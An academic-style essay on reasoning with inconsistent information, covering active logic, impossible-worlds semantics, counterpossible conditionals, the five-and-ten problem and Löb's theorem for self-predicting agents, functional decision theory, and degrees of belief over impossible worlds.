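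An agent using active logic reasons one step at a time and keeps track of the time as it reasons. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests that a step might last about a tenth of a second. Most beliefs carry over from one step to the next, but as *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning* explains, the belief about the current time does not. When a sentence and its negation appear together, the agent records the conflict and carries neither forward.

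Suppose the clerk applies modus ponens, addition and disjunctive syllogism to everything believed at the previous step, and that contradictory beliefs lapse immediately:

| Step | What the clerk believes |
|---|---|
| 0 | O, not-O, O→L |
| 1 | O→L, L, "O or M", and that O and not-O conflicted at step 0 |
| 2 | the same, with further additions such as "L or M" |

The clerk never reaches M by the usual route, because the clerk has dropped not-O by the time "O or M" is derived. This depends on both the timing and the other rules. If O and not-O lasted one step longer, the clerk could infer M from not-O and "O or M". If the clerk could join O and not-O into one sentence at step 1, that sentence would yield both of them again at step 2, and M would follow at step 3. An active logic must therefore tightly limit what an agent may derive from a contradiction, as well as have a rule for dropping it.

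The clerk also keeps L after losing O, which was the reason for believing L. Withdrawing conclusions that have lost their support would require another rule.

Applied to the file about the wind, the same rules lead the clerk to derive L at step 2, where it conflicts with not-L, so neither carries over to step 3. But W and W→L are still there at step 2, so modus ponens produces L again at step 3. No rule restores not-L, because it was an entry in the file and was not derived from other entries. The clerk ends up believing L only because it can be derived again, even though nobody has found out whether lorries may cross. Active logic lets an agent react to a contradiction, but the agent still needs some way to judge which of the two conflicting beliefs to trust.

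### Realizing a truth

Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, models reasoning by removing worlds instead of expanding them. When an agent realizes that A is true, it discards every impossible world where A is not true and keeps all the possible ones. The operator [A] describes the result:

> [A]C is true at a possible world w if and only if either A is false at w, or C is true at w after we remove every impossible world where A is not true.

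Mai proves that when "if A then C" is valid, an agent who knows A will know C after realizing C, provided C does not itself mention knowledge or realization. The agent is therefore not omniscient, but it is in a position to know the consequences of what it knows. Mai writes about knowledge, but the models do not require what an agent knows to be true, so we can apply them to the clerk's beliefs.

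"If O and not-O, then M" is valid in classical logic. So if the clerk believes "O and not-O", the clerk believes M after realizing M. This is harmless at the world w from the earlier model, because the museum is not shut there. Nobody can realize a falsehood, so any claim about what would follow from realizing one is vacuously true.

L, the claim about the lorries, is true at w, so the clerk can realize it. But L is not true at i, the clerk's only accessible world, so the clerk discards i and has no accessible worlds left. The clerk then believes everything, including M.

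We can prevent this by also giving the clerk access to i+L, a world where L and the three entries are true. Realizing L then removes i and leaves i+L, so the clerk believes L but not M. This requires i+L to be accessible before the clerk infers L. Bjerring and Skipper's model does not require this, because it adds the expanded world when the clerk makes the inference.

Realization also doesn't depend on any premises. If the museum really were shut and the clerk had access to a world where M was true, the clerk could realize M even though nothing in the file supports it. Mai sets aside the question of how realizations relate to inferences. The logic describes what happens to an agent's beliefs when the agent recognises a truth, but doesn't explain why the clerk is better placed to recognise L than M.

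Mai prefers this approach partly because removing worlds is mathematically simpler than choosing expansions. Mai also finds a possible gap in Bjerring and Skipper's definition of a choice. Suppose the radii of three accessible worlds are {u}, {u, v} and {v}. No set of worlds has exactly one member in common with each radius, because it would have to contain both u and v, and would then share two members with {u, v}. We can close the gap by selecting from each radius separately, taking u from the first two and v from the third.

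### Belief as easy computation

Soysal objects that Bjerring and Skipper attribute too few beliefs to agents. Suppose Ola has never thought about 19,822 but can say immediately that adding 2 gives 19,824. On their account, Ola may not believe this until she has done the sum. On Soysal's account, she already believes it, because having a belief means being disposed to act on it, and a disposition can include a short computation.

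The idea builds on algorithmic models, where an agent knows a sentence if its algorithm returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true at every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false at at least one of those worlds. It may also return "?". In the basic model the algorithm has no time limit, so an agent could count as knowing something that would take it years to work out. The computer scientist Ho Ngoc Duc added time limits, defining a separate notion of knowledge for each number of time units.

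Soysal uses a single time threshold, ε, of perhaps a few seconds, which varies with the context. The model also keeps impossible worlds. A world is accessible if every sentence for which the agent's algorithm outputs "Yes" within ε is true there, and no sentence for which it outputs "No" within ε is true there. The agent therefore believes A if and only if its algorithm outputs "Yes" for A within ε. The proof uses an open world where exactly the sentences that get a "Yes" within ε are true. That world is accessible, so the agent believes nothing else. Open worlds still store a list of beliefs, but the algorithm now explains why those beliefs are on it.

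These beliefs are not closed under easy inference, because the time spent on recall and inference adds up. An agent may need most of its allotted time to recall A and A→C, and run out before it can combine them. It then believes both premises but not C, although C is only one step away.

Soysal also argues that the length of a derivation is a poor guide to its difficulty. A person may remember a theorem whose proof is very long, but fail to find a two-step proof because there are too many possible first steps. This objection seems right, and it applies to any model that counts steps without describing how the agent searches for them.

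The answers for the bridge file depend on the algorithm. One that looks for a sentence in the file and then tries modus ponens once will return "Yes" for O, not-O, O→L and L, and "?" for M. Many theorem provers instead add the negation of the query to the file and search for a contradiction. Given the query M, such a program would add not-M, find O and not-O, and return "Yes". It would do the same for any other query, perhaps well within the time limit.

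One of Soysal's further conditions for logically competent agents is that an agent's algorithm says "Yes" to not-A exactly when it says "No" to A, and "No" to not-A exactly when it says "Yes" to A. A competent agent therefore never believes both A and not-A. Soysal welcomes this result, but it implies that the clerk can't be competent while believing both entries, however sensibly the clerk reasons about lorries and museums. We can still model the clerk if we drop the condition, but we then lose part of Soysal's account of competence and need another explanation of what the clerk is doing well.

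## Supposing the impossible

The clerk can believe that the bridge is open and still ask what would happen if it were shut. A belief rules out the worlds where it is false. To suppose a claim, the clerk briefly sets beliefs aside and considers worlds where the claim is true, including worlds already ruled out. The clerk can then draw conclusions and drop the supposition without changing any belief. Mathematicians do this in a *reductio ad absurdum*, where they suppose the negation of what they want to prove and derive a contradiction.

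Explosion can therefore cause problems even when a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone may be certain that the bridge is open and still wonder whether the museum would be shut if the bridge were both open and not open. The natural answer is no, but under the usual theory of such conditionals the answer is yes.

### Why every counterpossible comes out true

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if something else were so. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis evaluated counterfactuals with possible worlds. In simplified form, their clause is:

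> "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true at w if and only if C is true at all the possible worlds closest to w where A is true.

The closest worlds are those most similar to w in the respects that matter in the conversation. To assess "if the bridge had been shut, the lorries would have taken the ferry", we look at worlds that differ from ours only as much as a shut bridge requires.

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent, or "if" part, is impossible. No possible world makes the antecedent true, so there is no closest world where the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. The conditional is therefore true whatever the consequent is. The clerk with no accessible worlds believed everything for the same reason.

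*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the result with a pair of sentences adapted from Nolan. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compass, and this is impossible. The first sentence is that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the Andes would have cared. The second is that if he had, they would not have cared. The first seems false and the second true, yet the standard account makes both true.

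In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson accepts this result and derives it from two modest assumptions. The first is that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its antecedent true and which of those also make its consequent true. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets are empty, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. The second is that "if A were the case, A would be the case" is always true, even when A is impossible. Some counterpossibles are therefore true, which means they all are.

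Counterpossibles can still be informative on Williamson's view. The view makes it true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing this conditional, because nobody had independent grounds for accepting it.

Opponents reject the first assumption, partly because people seem to reason well about theories that could not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a classical logician considering intuitionistic logic. If that logic were correct, "A or not-A" would not be a law, but explosion still would be. The encyclopedia also quotes Hartry Field's remark that we can say nothing sensible about how things would be if there were no number 17, but a good deal about what would follow if the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, were false. In the second case, mathematicians know which alternative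 theory to consider.

### Closeness among impossible worlds

The obvious repair is to delete the word "possible" from the clause. Nolan traces this idea to Richard Routley in 1989 and gives the example of Hobbes squaring the circle. In the closest worlds where Hobbes does this, he makes a famous discovery. There are also impossible worlds where he squares the circle and turns into a werewolf, but they are further from ours.

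Berto and colleagues give a simple model. Some of its worlds are possible and the rest are open. For each sentence A, a relation links a world w to its "A-alternatives", which are meant to be just like w except that A is true. The counterfactual is true at a possible world w if C is true at all the A-alternatives of w. Two conditions preserve basic logic:

- A is true at every A-alternative, so "if A were the case, A would be the case" is valid.
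- If A is already true at w, then w is one of its own A-alternatives, so modus ponens is valid for counterfactuals.

Now let A be "the bridge is open and not open" and M be "the museum is shut". Suppose the only A-alternative of w is an open world where A is true and M is not. Then it is false at w that the museum would be shut if the bridge were both open and not open.

The model gives up the rule that if C would have been the case under a supposition, so would whatever follows logically from C. Any account that avoids explosion under a supposition has to restrict this rule or change the logic. In classical logic, "O and not-O" entails "M and not-M". Since every sentence counterfactually implies itself, it would follow by the rule that if the bridge were both open and not open, the museum would be both shut and not shut.

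Berto and colleagues can still keep the rule for possible antecedents if they adopt a principle that Nolan proposed in 1997, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. Under this condition, every possible world is closer to a given possible world than any impossible world is. In the model, this means that if A is possible, all the A-alternatives of a possible world are possible too. We can then ignore impossible worlds whenever we suppose something possible, and nothing possible counterfactually implies anything impossible.

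As a claim about overall similarity, the principle is doubtful. A world exactly like ours except that one enormous sum has a wrong last digit seems more like ours than a possible world containing no matter. Berto and colleagues concede that the principle is somewhat contentious on this reading. They find it more natural if the alternatives are worlds where everything else stays the same, because then supposing something possible gives us no reason to break the laws of logic.

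Some counterfactuals seem true even though the antecedent is possible and the consequent is impossible. Suppose you are certain that a calculator never makes mistakes. You might then say that if it had displayed 13 for 5 + 7, the sum would have been 13. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek describes a more serious case, in which an agent knows its own program. The agent could have had a different program, so its program could have selected a different action. But if the agent is certain that it would have had this program regardless, then to consider a different action it must consider a world where this program gives a different output for the same input, which is mathematically impossible.

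The natural reply is that the calculator would have been faulty. Likewise, the agent would have been running a different program. Nolan's principle therefore seems right for most ordinary counterfactuals, and the exception arises only if we hold the program fixed.

### Imagining and importing

*Impossible Worlds and the Logic of Imagination* (Berto 2017) applies similar models to imagination. Imagining a claim, in Berto's sense, requires representing a scenario where it is true, whereas a mathematician starting a proof can merely assume it. For example, someone reading a Sherlock Holmes story imagines a man living in London, and also takes him to live in the United Kingdom and to have kidneys, although the stories may mention neither. Logic alone does not supply these details, so the reader adds them from background knowledge, as long as nothing in the story conflicts with them.

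Berto writes [A]B for "in the act of imagining whose explicit content is A, the agent imagines B". Each explicit content selects its own set of accessible worlds, and [A]B is true at a possible world if B is true at every world that A makes accessible from it. The antecedent of a counterfactual similarly selects the worlds at which the consequent is evaluated. Hintikka's clause for belief, by contrast, uses one set of accessible worlds for everything the agent believes.

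Since the accessible worlds may be open, the clerk's imaginings, like the clerk's beliefs, need not be consistent or closed under entailment, or include every logical truth. An earlier logic of imagination by Heinrich Wansing allows some of these failures but implies that anyone who imagines a sentence also imagines every sentence equivalent to it. Berto objects that someone with no concept of a museum could imagine O without imagining the equivalent "O or (O and M)". His account still gives imagination a minimal structure of parts and wholes, which makes some inferences valid.

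Importing facts gives the clerk a positive reason to reject M. A clerk who knows that the museum is open today will carry that fact over when imagining that the bridge is both open and not open. But the clerk also knows that no bridge is both open and not open, and should not import that. Berto says that the selection of facts depends heavily on context. The model records which facts the clerk imports but does not specify which ones the clerk should import.

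### Williamson's objections

In an example of Nolan's, someone is asked what 5 + 7 is and answers 11. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would have got the sum right. Williamson replies that such judgements fail when we think them through. He argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by subtracting 1 eleven more times we find that 0 would be 1. The person gave 0 right answers, so the number of right answers would have been 1.

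Berto and colleagues answer that Williamson's argument holds too much fixed. To conclude that the person would have got the sum *wrong*, we need to hold fixed only what the question was, what the answer was, and that 11 is not 13. Williamson also needs the ordinary facts about subtraction and the link between the number of right answers and whether the person answered correctly. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has already supposed that addition works differently, so they have little reason to keep subtraction as it is.

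Williamson's second objection concerns names. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it continued on its course, then it would have hit Phosphorus. Williamson regards this inference as plainly valid, but the model allows it to fail, because Hesperus and Phosphorus can be different planets at an impossible world. Berto and colleagues want some inferences of this kind to fail. If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus, but it does not follow that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus. For the rocket, they add the premise that it could have continued on its course. Nolan's principle then implies that only possible worlds matter, and the two names are interchangeable at those worlds. This is a good reply, but anyone who rejects Nolan's principle because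 of Kocurek's agent needs a different reply.

Williamson has a better argument from mathematical practice. One proof that there is no largest prime begins by supposing that there is one, p, then multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to p and adds 1. If p were the largest prime, the resulting number would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, since it is greater than p. Both claims are counterpossibles, and both should be true, but it is unclear why they would be true if we may evaluate them at worlds where the laws of arithmetic fail.

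Berto and colleagues reply that the context of a proof requires us to hold the rest of arithmetic fixed. In a discussion of whether there is a greatest number, we might hold less fixed and reach other conclusions. Lewis had already said that the truth conditions of ordinary counterfactuals shift with context, so the reply does not make a special exception for counterpossibles. It does, however, rely heavily on context.

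Williamson still has to explain why the claim about Hobbes and the children seems false. The explanation is a rule of thumb:

Someone who accepts one of the conditionals "if A were the case, C would be" and "if A were the case, C would not be" should reject the other.

The rule is reliable when A is possible, as it nearly always is in daily life. In the Hobbes example, we imagine him drawing in a private room, conclude that the children would not have cared, and reject the opposite claim without noticing that A is impossible. Williamson compares this to the sentence "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". Most people are inclined to call it false, but logicians count it as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford. Williamson adds that when A leads to both C and not-C, the rule leads us to accept whichever we reach first, and that believers in impossible worlds mistake the order in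 which we reach conclusions for the closeness of worlds.

The rule does not explain all our judgements. Berto and colleagues point out that people accept both "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". Williamson can accommodate this pair, since the rule is fallible and reflection can override it. It is harder to explain why people reject both "if it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". The rule leads someone to reject one conditional only after accepting the other, so it cannot produce two rejections.

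Another question is how the rule fits with Williamson's theory of necessity, on which a claim is necessary if its negation would lead to a contradiction. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that this theory trivialises our judgements about what is necessary and possible when it is combined with the more general heuristic of judging a conditional by supposing its antecedent and assessing its consequent, and both are understood as Williamson intends.

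This debate relies heavily on which sentences sound true, and Williamson is right to be wary of that evidence. Computability theory offers a different kind. No algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic are valid. If one could, an algorithm could also decide which programs eventually halt, but it would not follow that an algorithm could decide every truth of arithmetic. Mathematicians can prove both points by studying an imaginary device, an oracle, that answers questions about validity while everything else about computation stays the same. Here a theory specifies what to hold fixed, and the distinction between the true and the false conditional does useful work. (A defender of Williamson can say that the theorems concern oracles and that the counterfactuals merely summarise them.)

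### The five-and-ten problem

The truth of counterpossibles matters in practice to an agent that can predict its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a computer program that knows its own code and its environment's code. It has to work out what would happen if it took each bill. But it will take only one, and which one is a mathematical consequence of its code. Supposing that it takes the other therefore means supposing something logically impossible.

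Ordinary probability does not help an agent evaluate an action it is certain it will not take. The probability of receiving $10 given that the agent takes the $10 bill is the probability that it does both, divided by the probability that it takes the bill. If the agent is certain that it will not take the bill, this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Suppose instead that the agent relies on proofs. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y may each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The environment pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Given enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although it looks as though it would find none and take the $10.

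The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If □S means that S is provable in some formal system, Löb's theorem states that whenever the system proves □S→S, it also proves S. This is surprising because □S→S means only that S is true if it is provable, which seems harmless to believe about any sentence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the conditions behind the theorem. Two are the principles that gave closure for belief, now applied to provability: necessitation (if the system proves A, it also proves □A) and axiom K (it proves that if A→B and A are provable, so is B). The system must also prove that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable (axiom 4). Finally, it must be able to express sentences about themselves. Let T be a sentence equivalent to "if T is provable, then S", or □T→S. The proof then runs as follows:

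1. T→(□T→S) (from the definition of T)
2. □T→□(□T→S) (from 1, by necessitation and K)
3. □T→(□□T→□S) (from 2, by K)
4. □T→□□T (axiom 4)
5. □T→□S (from 3 and 4)
6. □S→S (the assumption)
7. □T→S (from 5 and 6)
8. T (from 7, by the definition of T)
9. □T (from 8, by necessitation)
10. S (from 7 and 9)

Many standard logics of belief, which read □ as "the agent believes", meet the same conditions. Some of them also include axiom D, which implies that the agent does not believe a contradiction. So if S is a contradiction, □S→S is a theorem, and by Löb's argument S is a theorem too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that such logics become inconsistent once agents can form these self-referential sentences, and it proposes weaker logics that avoid the problem.

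To apply the theorem to the two bills, let S be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Now suppose that S is provable:

- The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
- It therefore gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
- It does not take the $10, so the second half is also true, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.

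So if S is provable, S is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S→S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and this conditional is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

The agent can make this error without believing a contradiction. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is here equivalent to "I do not take the $10, or I get $0", which follows from "I do not take the $10" by addition alone. The agent would use disjunctive syllogism, the other step in the proof of explosion, only if it went on to suppose that it takes the $10 and inferred that it gets nothing. So an agent that can prove it will not take the $10 can still derive the harmful conditional in a logic that drops disjunctive syllogism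 but keeps addition.

### Attempts to repair the agent

We could make the agent accept any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then choose the better action. It then takes the $10, because very short proofs show that each bill pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that making the environment harder to predict, without changing what it does, lengthens the non-spurious proofs while hardly lengthening the spurious ones, so the shortest proof is then spurious. In Williamson's account of everyday judgement, the verdict similarly depends on which of two incompatible consequences emerges first. Relying on that order may be harmless in a conversation about Hobbes, but it is a poor way to choose between actions.

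*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a related procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to assess a program that always outputs Low. The procedure can prove that the program does not output Medium, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. If it checks Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the best action.

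The procedure does better when it assesses its own choice. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to take either that action, which is impossible if the proof system is consistent, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the procedure gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. Some designs can therefore avoid spurious proofs, but the procedure's failure with other programs casts doubt on whether proving material conditionals is the right way to evaluate options.

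Uncertainty is not a general remedy either. An agent that is 95 per cent confident it faces the two bills can repeat the spurious reasoning within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also lead an agent to expect the wrong consequences from an action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it imagines itself malfunctioning. Simply denying that the agent is logically omniscient does not help, since an agent that knows only some of the consequences of its code may still know what it will do.

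We can force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the consequences. This works in many cases, but the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's character or source code. A random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would reject a candidate who had a settled policy of stealing.

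### Logical counterfactuals in decision theory

Some decision theorists have made impossible suppositions central to rational choice. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. Neither program causes the other's action, so if the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Programs that follow this theory therefore both defect, and each gets 1.

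In functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, the agent instead considers what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output. Both programs run the same algorithm. If it output "cooperate", both would get 2, and if it output "defect", both would get 1, so the algorithm outputs "cooperate". However, an algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so to evaluate "defect", the agent must suppose that a mathematical truth is false.

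Supporters of functional decision theory acknowledge the difficulty. Kocurek quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as calling the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback" of the theory relative to causal decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) says that a full specification of the theory needs both non-trivial counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents and a notion of similarity between algorithms.

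Soares and Fallenstein show how much remains unspecified. They consider a graph with one node for the algorithm's output and arrows to everything that depends on it. An agent could change the node and trace the effects. To draw the graph, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if the other player had written it in a different programming language. It would also need to know how a change would affect programs that only partly resemble its own or contain an imperfect model of it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when an algorithm outputs something other than its actual output, and how that failure affects other statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful, and express the same doubt in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

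Kocurek thinks that most agents can avoid the problem. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually use, or whichever function I would be using in the situation being considered. On the second reading, my decision algorithm could output "defect", because I could have had a different algorithm. This reading suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use, and Kocurek thinks it arguably gives the recommendations that supporters of the theory want. The problem remains for an agent that knows its own source code and holds it fixed. This is the agent that violated Nolan's principle, and the kind that supporters had in mind when they developed the theory.

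Other critics reject functional decision theory's recommendations. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a transparent box if it expected you to leave a second box containing $1,000. You can see the million. Under the theory, you should leave the $1,000, while Schwarz maintains that the rational choice is to take both boxes. A theory of counterpossibles would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which supposition should guide the choice.

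### What impossible worlds contribute

On the Stalnaker–Lewis account, if taking the $10 is impossible, then "if the agent took the $10, it would get $10" and "if the agent took the $10, it would get $0" are both true. An agent that relied on such conditionals would have no basis for choosing. Impossible-worlds semantics avoids this problem by including an open world where the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, and another where it takes the $10 and gets nothing. If the first world is closer, only the first conditional is true, and the agent can conclude that it should take the $10.

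The model does not explain why the first world is closer. A plausible answer is that it departs only from the agent's code, while the second also departs from the code of the environment. But counting departures gives no clear answer for the two identical programs. Suppose that both in fact defect, and compare two worlds where the first program cooperates:

| Impossible world | First program | Second program | What stays the same | First program's payoff |
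|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | cooperates | cooperates | the two programs still match | 2 |
| b | cooperates | defects | the second program still defects | 0 |

In the actual world, defecting yields 1. If a is closer, the first program should cooperate, as functional decision theory recommends. If b is closer, it should defect, as causal decision theory recommends. Impossible worlds let us state the problem precisely, but we cannot use closeness to decide between the theories, because we would need to know which theory was right before we could choose the ranking.

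Kocurek similarly suggests that there is arguably no universal ordering of worlds by similarity for counterpossibles, and that it may be better to develop orderings for particular applications. Kocurek also favours an alternative to impossible worlds, on which supposing the impossible means reinterpreting some of our words. To suppose that a contradiction is true, for example, we consider an interpretation of "not" on which it could be. For simple counterfactual languages, this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds. It also helps with Schwarz's worry that supposing the impossible would break the laws of probability. The agent's "not" can be non-classical under the supposition while the theorist's "not", which appears in those laws, remains classical. But the agent must still decide which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that this depends on context.

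Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might use standard machine learning to learn which orderings serve them best. Closeness would then be judged by results instead of intuitions. The main difficulty appears in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that wrongly expects nothing from the $10 never takes it and so never discovers the mistake. To learn, the agent would have to try actions that look bad under its current ordering, and the security guard's interviewer responds differently to an action tried as an experiment than to the same action adopted as a policy.

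## Degrees of belief over impossible worlds

So far the clerk has either believed a sentence or not. But people are often only fairly sure that a bridge is open, and we can describe this with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A clerk who is only fairly sure of each entry has not accepted a contradiction, but we may still need impossible worlds because ordinary probability has its own form of logical omniscience.

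### Omniscience in ordinary probability

Suppose we give each possible world a weight, so that the weights sum to 1, and let the credence in a sentence be the total weight of the worlds where it is true. A logical truth is true at every world, so the credence in it is 1. If A entails C, then C is true wherever A is, so the credence in C is at least the credence in A. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, call these the two main sources of omniscience in the orthodox theory.

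*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" entails it, because any sentence entails a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

The theory avoids explosion from contradictory beliefs only by excluding such beliefs. Some world must receive weight, so the set of accessible worlds cannot be empty, and the credences in O and not-O must sum to 1. Elliott (2017) points out in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that if belief means credence 1, nobody can have inconsistent beliefs. If it means credence above some threshold greater than one half, nobody can believe both a sentence and its negation.

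Credences can be a little higher when the contradiction is hidden. In the file about the wind (O, W, O→(W→L) and not-L), all four entries can have credence 0.75 if the clerk is certain that exactly one is false and has no idea which. They cannot all have credence 0.9, though that is an ordinary level of trust in a file that nobody has checked. The worlds where some entry is false would then have a total weight of at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, leaving at least 0.6 for worlds where all four are true, and no possible world is like that.

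### Weights for the bridge file

Suppose the clerk has a credence of 0.6 in O and also 0.6 in not-O, perhaps because each entry came from a colleague who is usually right. Four possible worlds and the open world i, where only the three entries are true, are enough to represent this:

| World | Weight | Is the bridge open? | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (possible) | 0.35 | O | true | false |
| 2 (possible) | 0.05 | O | true | true |
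| 3 (possible) | 0.35 | not-O | false | false |
| 4 (possible) | 0.05 | not-O | false | true |
| i (open) | 0.20 | O and not-O | not true | not true |

The credence in O is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.6, and the credence in not-O is the same. O→L is true at all five worlds, so it has credence 1, while L has credence 0.4 and M has 0.1. In general, the credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1 plus the weight of the worlds where both are true, minus the weight of the worlds where neither is. So the credences in O and not-O sum to 1.2, and those in M and not-M sum to 0.8.

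As before, the proof of explosion fails at its first inference. "O or M" is true at worlds 1, 2 and 4, so its credence is 0.45, less than the 0.6 for O.

Degrees of belief also limit the effect of explosion if it holds at contradictory worlds. If we replaced i with a world where every sentence is true, the credence in M would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3, because i carries only a fifth of the weight. When the clerk believed the three entries outright, i was the only accessible world, so the same replacement would have made the clerk believe every sentence. But the model doesn't require the credence in M to be low. We could raise it by adding M to the sentences true at i, or by moving more weight to worlds 2 and 4.

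A careful clerk could also avoid incoherent credences by treating the entries as evidence. "The file contains O" and "the file contains not-O" are true together at some possible worlds, and a clerk who is certain of both might have a credence of 0.5 in O and leave the credence in M unchanged. This is probably a better way to use the file, and it doesn't require impossible worlds. Impossible worlds are needed to describe a clerk whose credences in O and not-O really are both 0.6.

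### Awareness models with probability

Halpern and Pucella review an earlier result that awareness models can represent the same beliefs as impossible-worlds models. That result depends on letting an agent have no accessible worlds, which is impossible once probabilities are assigned to those worlds. The accessible worlds in an awareness model are all possible, so every law of probability remains valid. Two equivalent sentences are therefore equally probable in the model, even if the agent doesn't know this.

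In impossible-worlds models, Halpern and Pucella prove, the only general constraint on the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. The weights of the worlds still sum to 1, and only the truth of sentences at the worlds is unusual. So if Alice has a credence of one third that a large number n is prime, we can give weight 1/3 to a world where it is prime and 2/3 to a world where it is composite. In an awareness model her credence would have to be 0 or 1. (Halpern and Pucella leave syntactic and algorithmic models out of this comparison, because what an agent knows in them does not depend on worlds or weights.)

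### Propositions that no sentence expresses

Elliott gives a method for producing almost any credences from open worlds. To get 0.6 for O, 0.6 for not-O and 0.1 for M, we can give weight 0.1 to a world where exactly these three sentences are true, 0.5 to a world where only O and not-O are true, and 0.4 to a world where nothing is true. These three credences match the table, but contradictory worlds now carry 0.6 of the weight instead of 0.2. If every world had to make each sentence or its negation true, the credences in a sentence and its negation could never sum to less than 1.

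Elliott's main objection is that the model assigns probabilities to many sets of worlds that no sentence expresses. Probability theory normally requires that if a set has a probability, so does its complement, and that if two sets have probabilities, so does their overlap. In the table, the worlds where O is not true have a total weight of 0.4, but the clerk's credence in not-O is 0.6, so not-O does not express that set. If every set of sentences counts as a world, no other sentence does either, because for any sentence S there is a world where O and S are both true. Nor is any sentence true at exactly the worlds where O and L are both true, since "O and L" can be missing from some of them. The model therefore assigns credences to at least as many inexpressible propositions as expressible ones. Elliott accepts that we may occasionally have a thought we cannot put into words, but finds it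 hard to believe that most of our thoughts are like this.

We could avoid the problem by allowing only worlds where exactly one of A and not-A is true, and where "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. Elliott argues that any other restriction that works would be arbitrary. But this one rules out the world i, and it makes the agent logically omniscient about everything that can be expressed with "not" and "and".

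We could instead assign credences only to sets that some sentence expresses. Elliott replies that the weights are then just a complicated way of listing the agent's credences. The list would also lack the structure that decision theorists rely on to derive numerical credences from an agent's preferences. Elliott would rather keep ordinary probability, and suspects that people are closer to coherence than they appear.

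The complaint about lists already applied to open worlds without weights, and it is just as fair with weights if we only want to record the clerk's credences at one moment. The weights are more useful when the clerk learns something.

### Betting on both entries

The best-known argument for coherent credences comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone with credence p in a sentence should pay any amount below p × $10 for a bet that pays $10 if the sentence is true. The clerk should therefore pay $5.90 each for a bet on O and a bet on not-O. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the clerk spends $11.80, gets back $10 and loses $1.80, whether the bridge is open or not.

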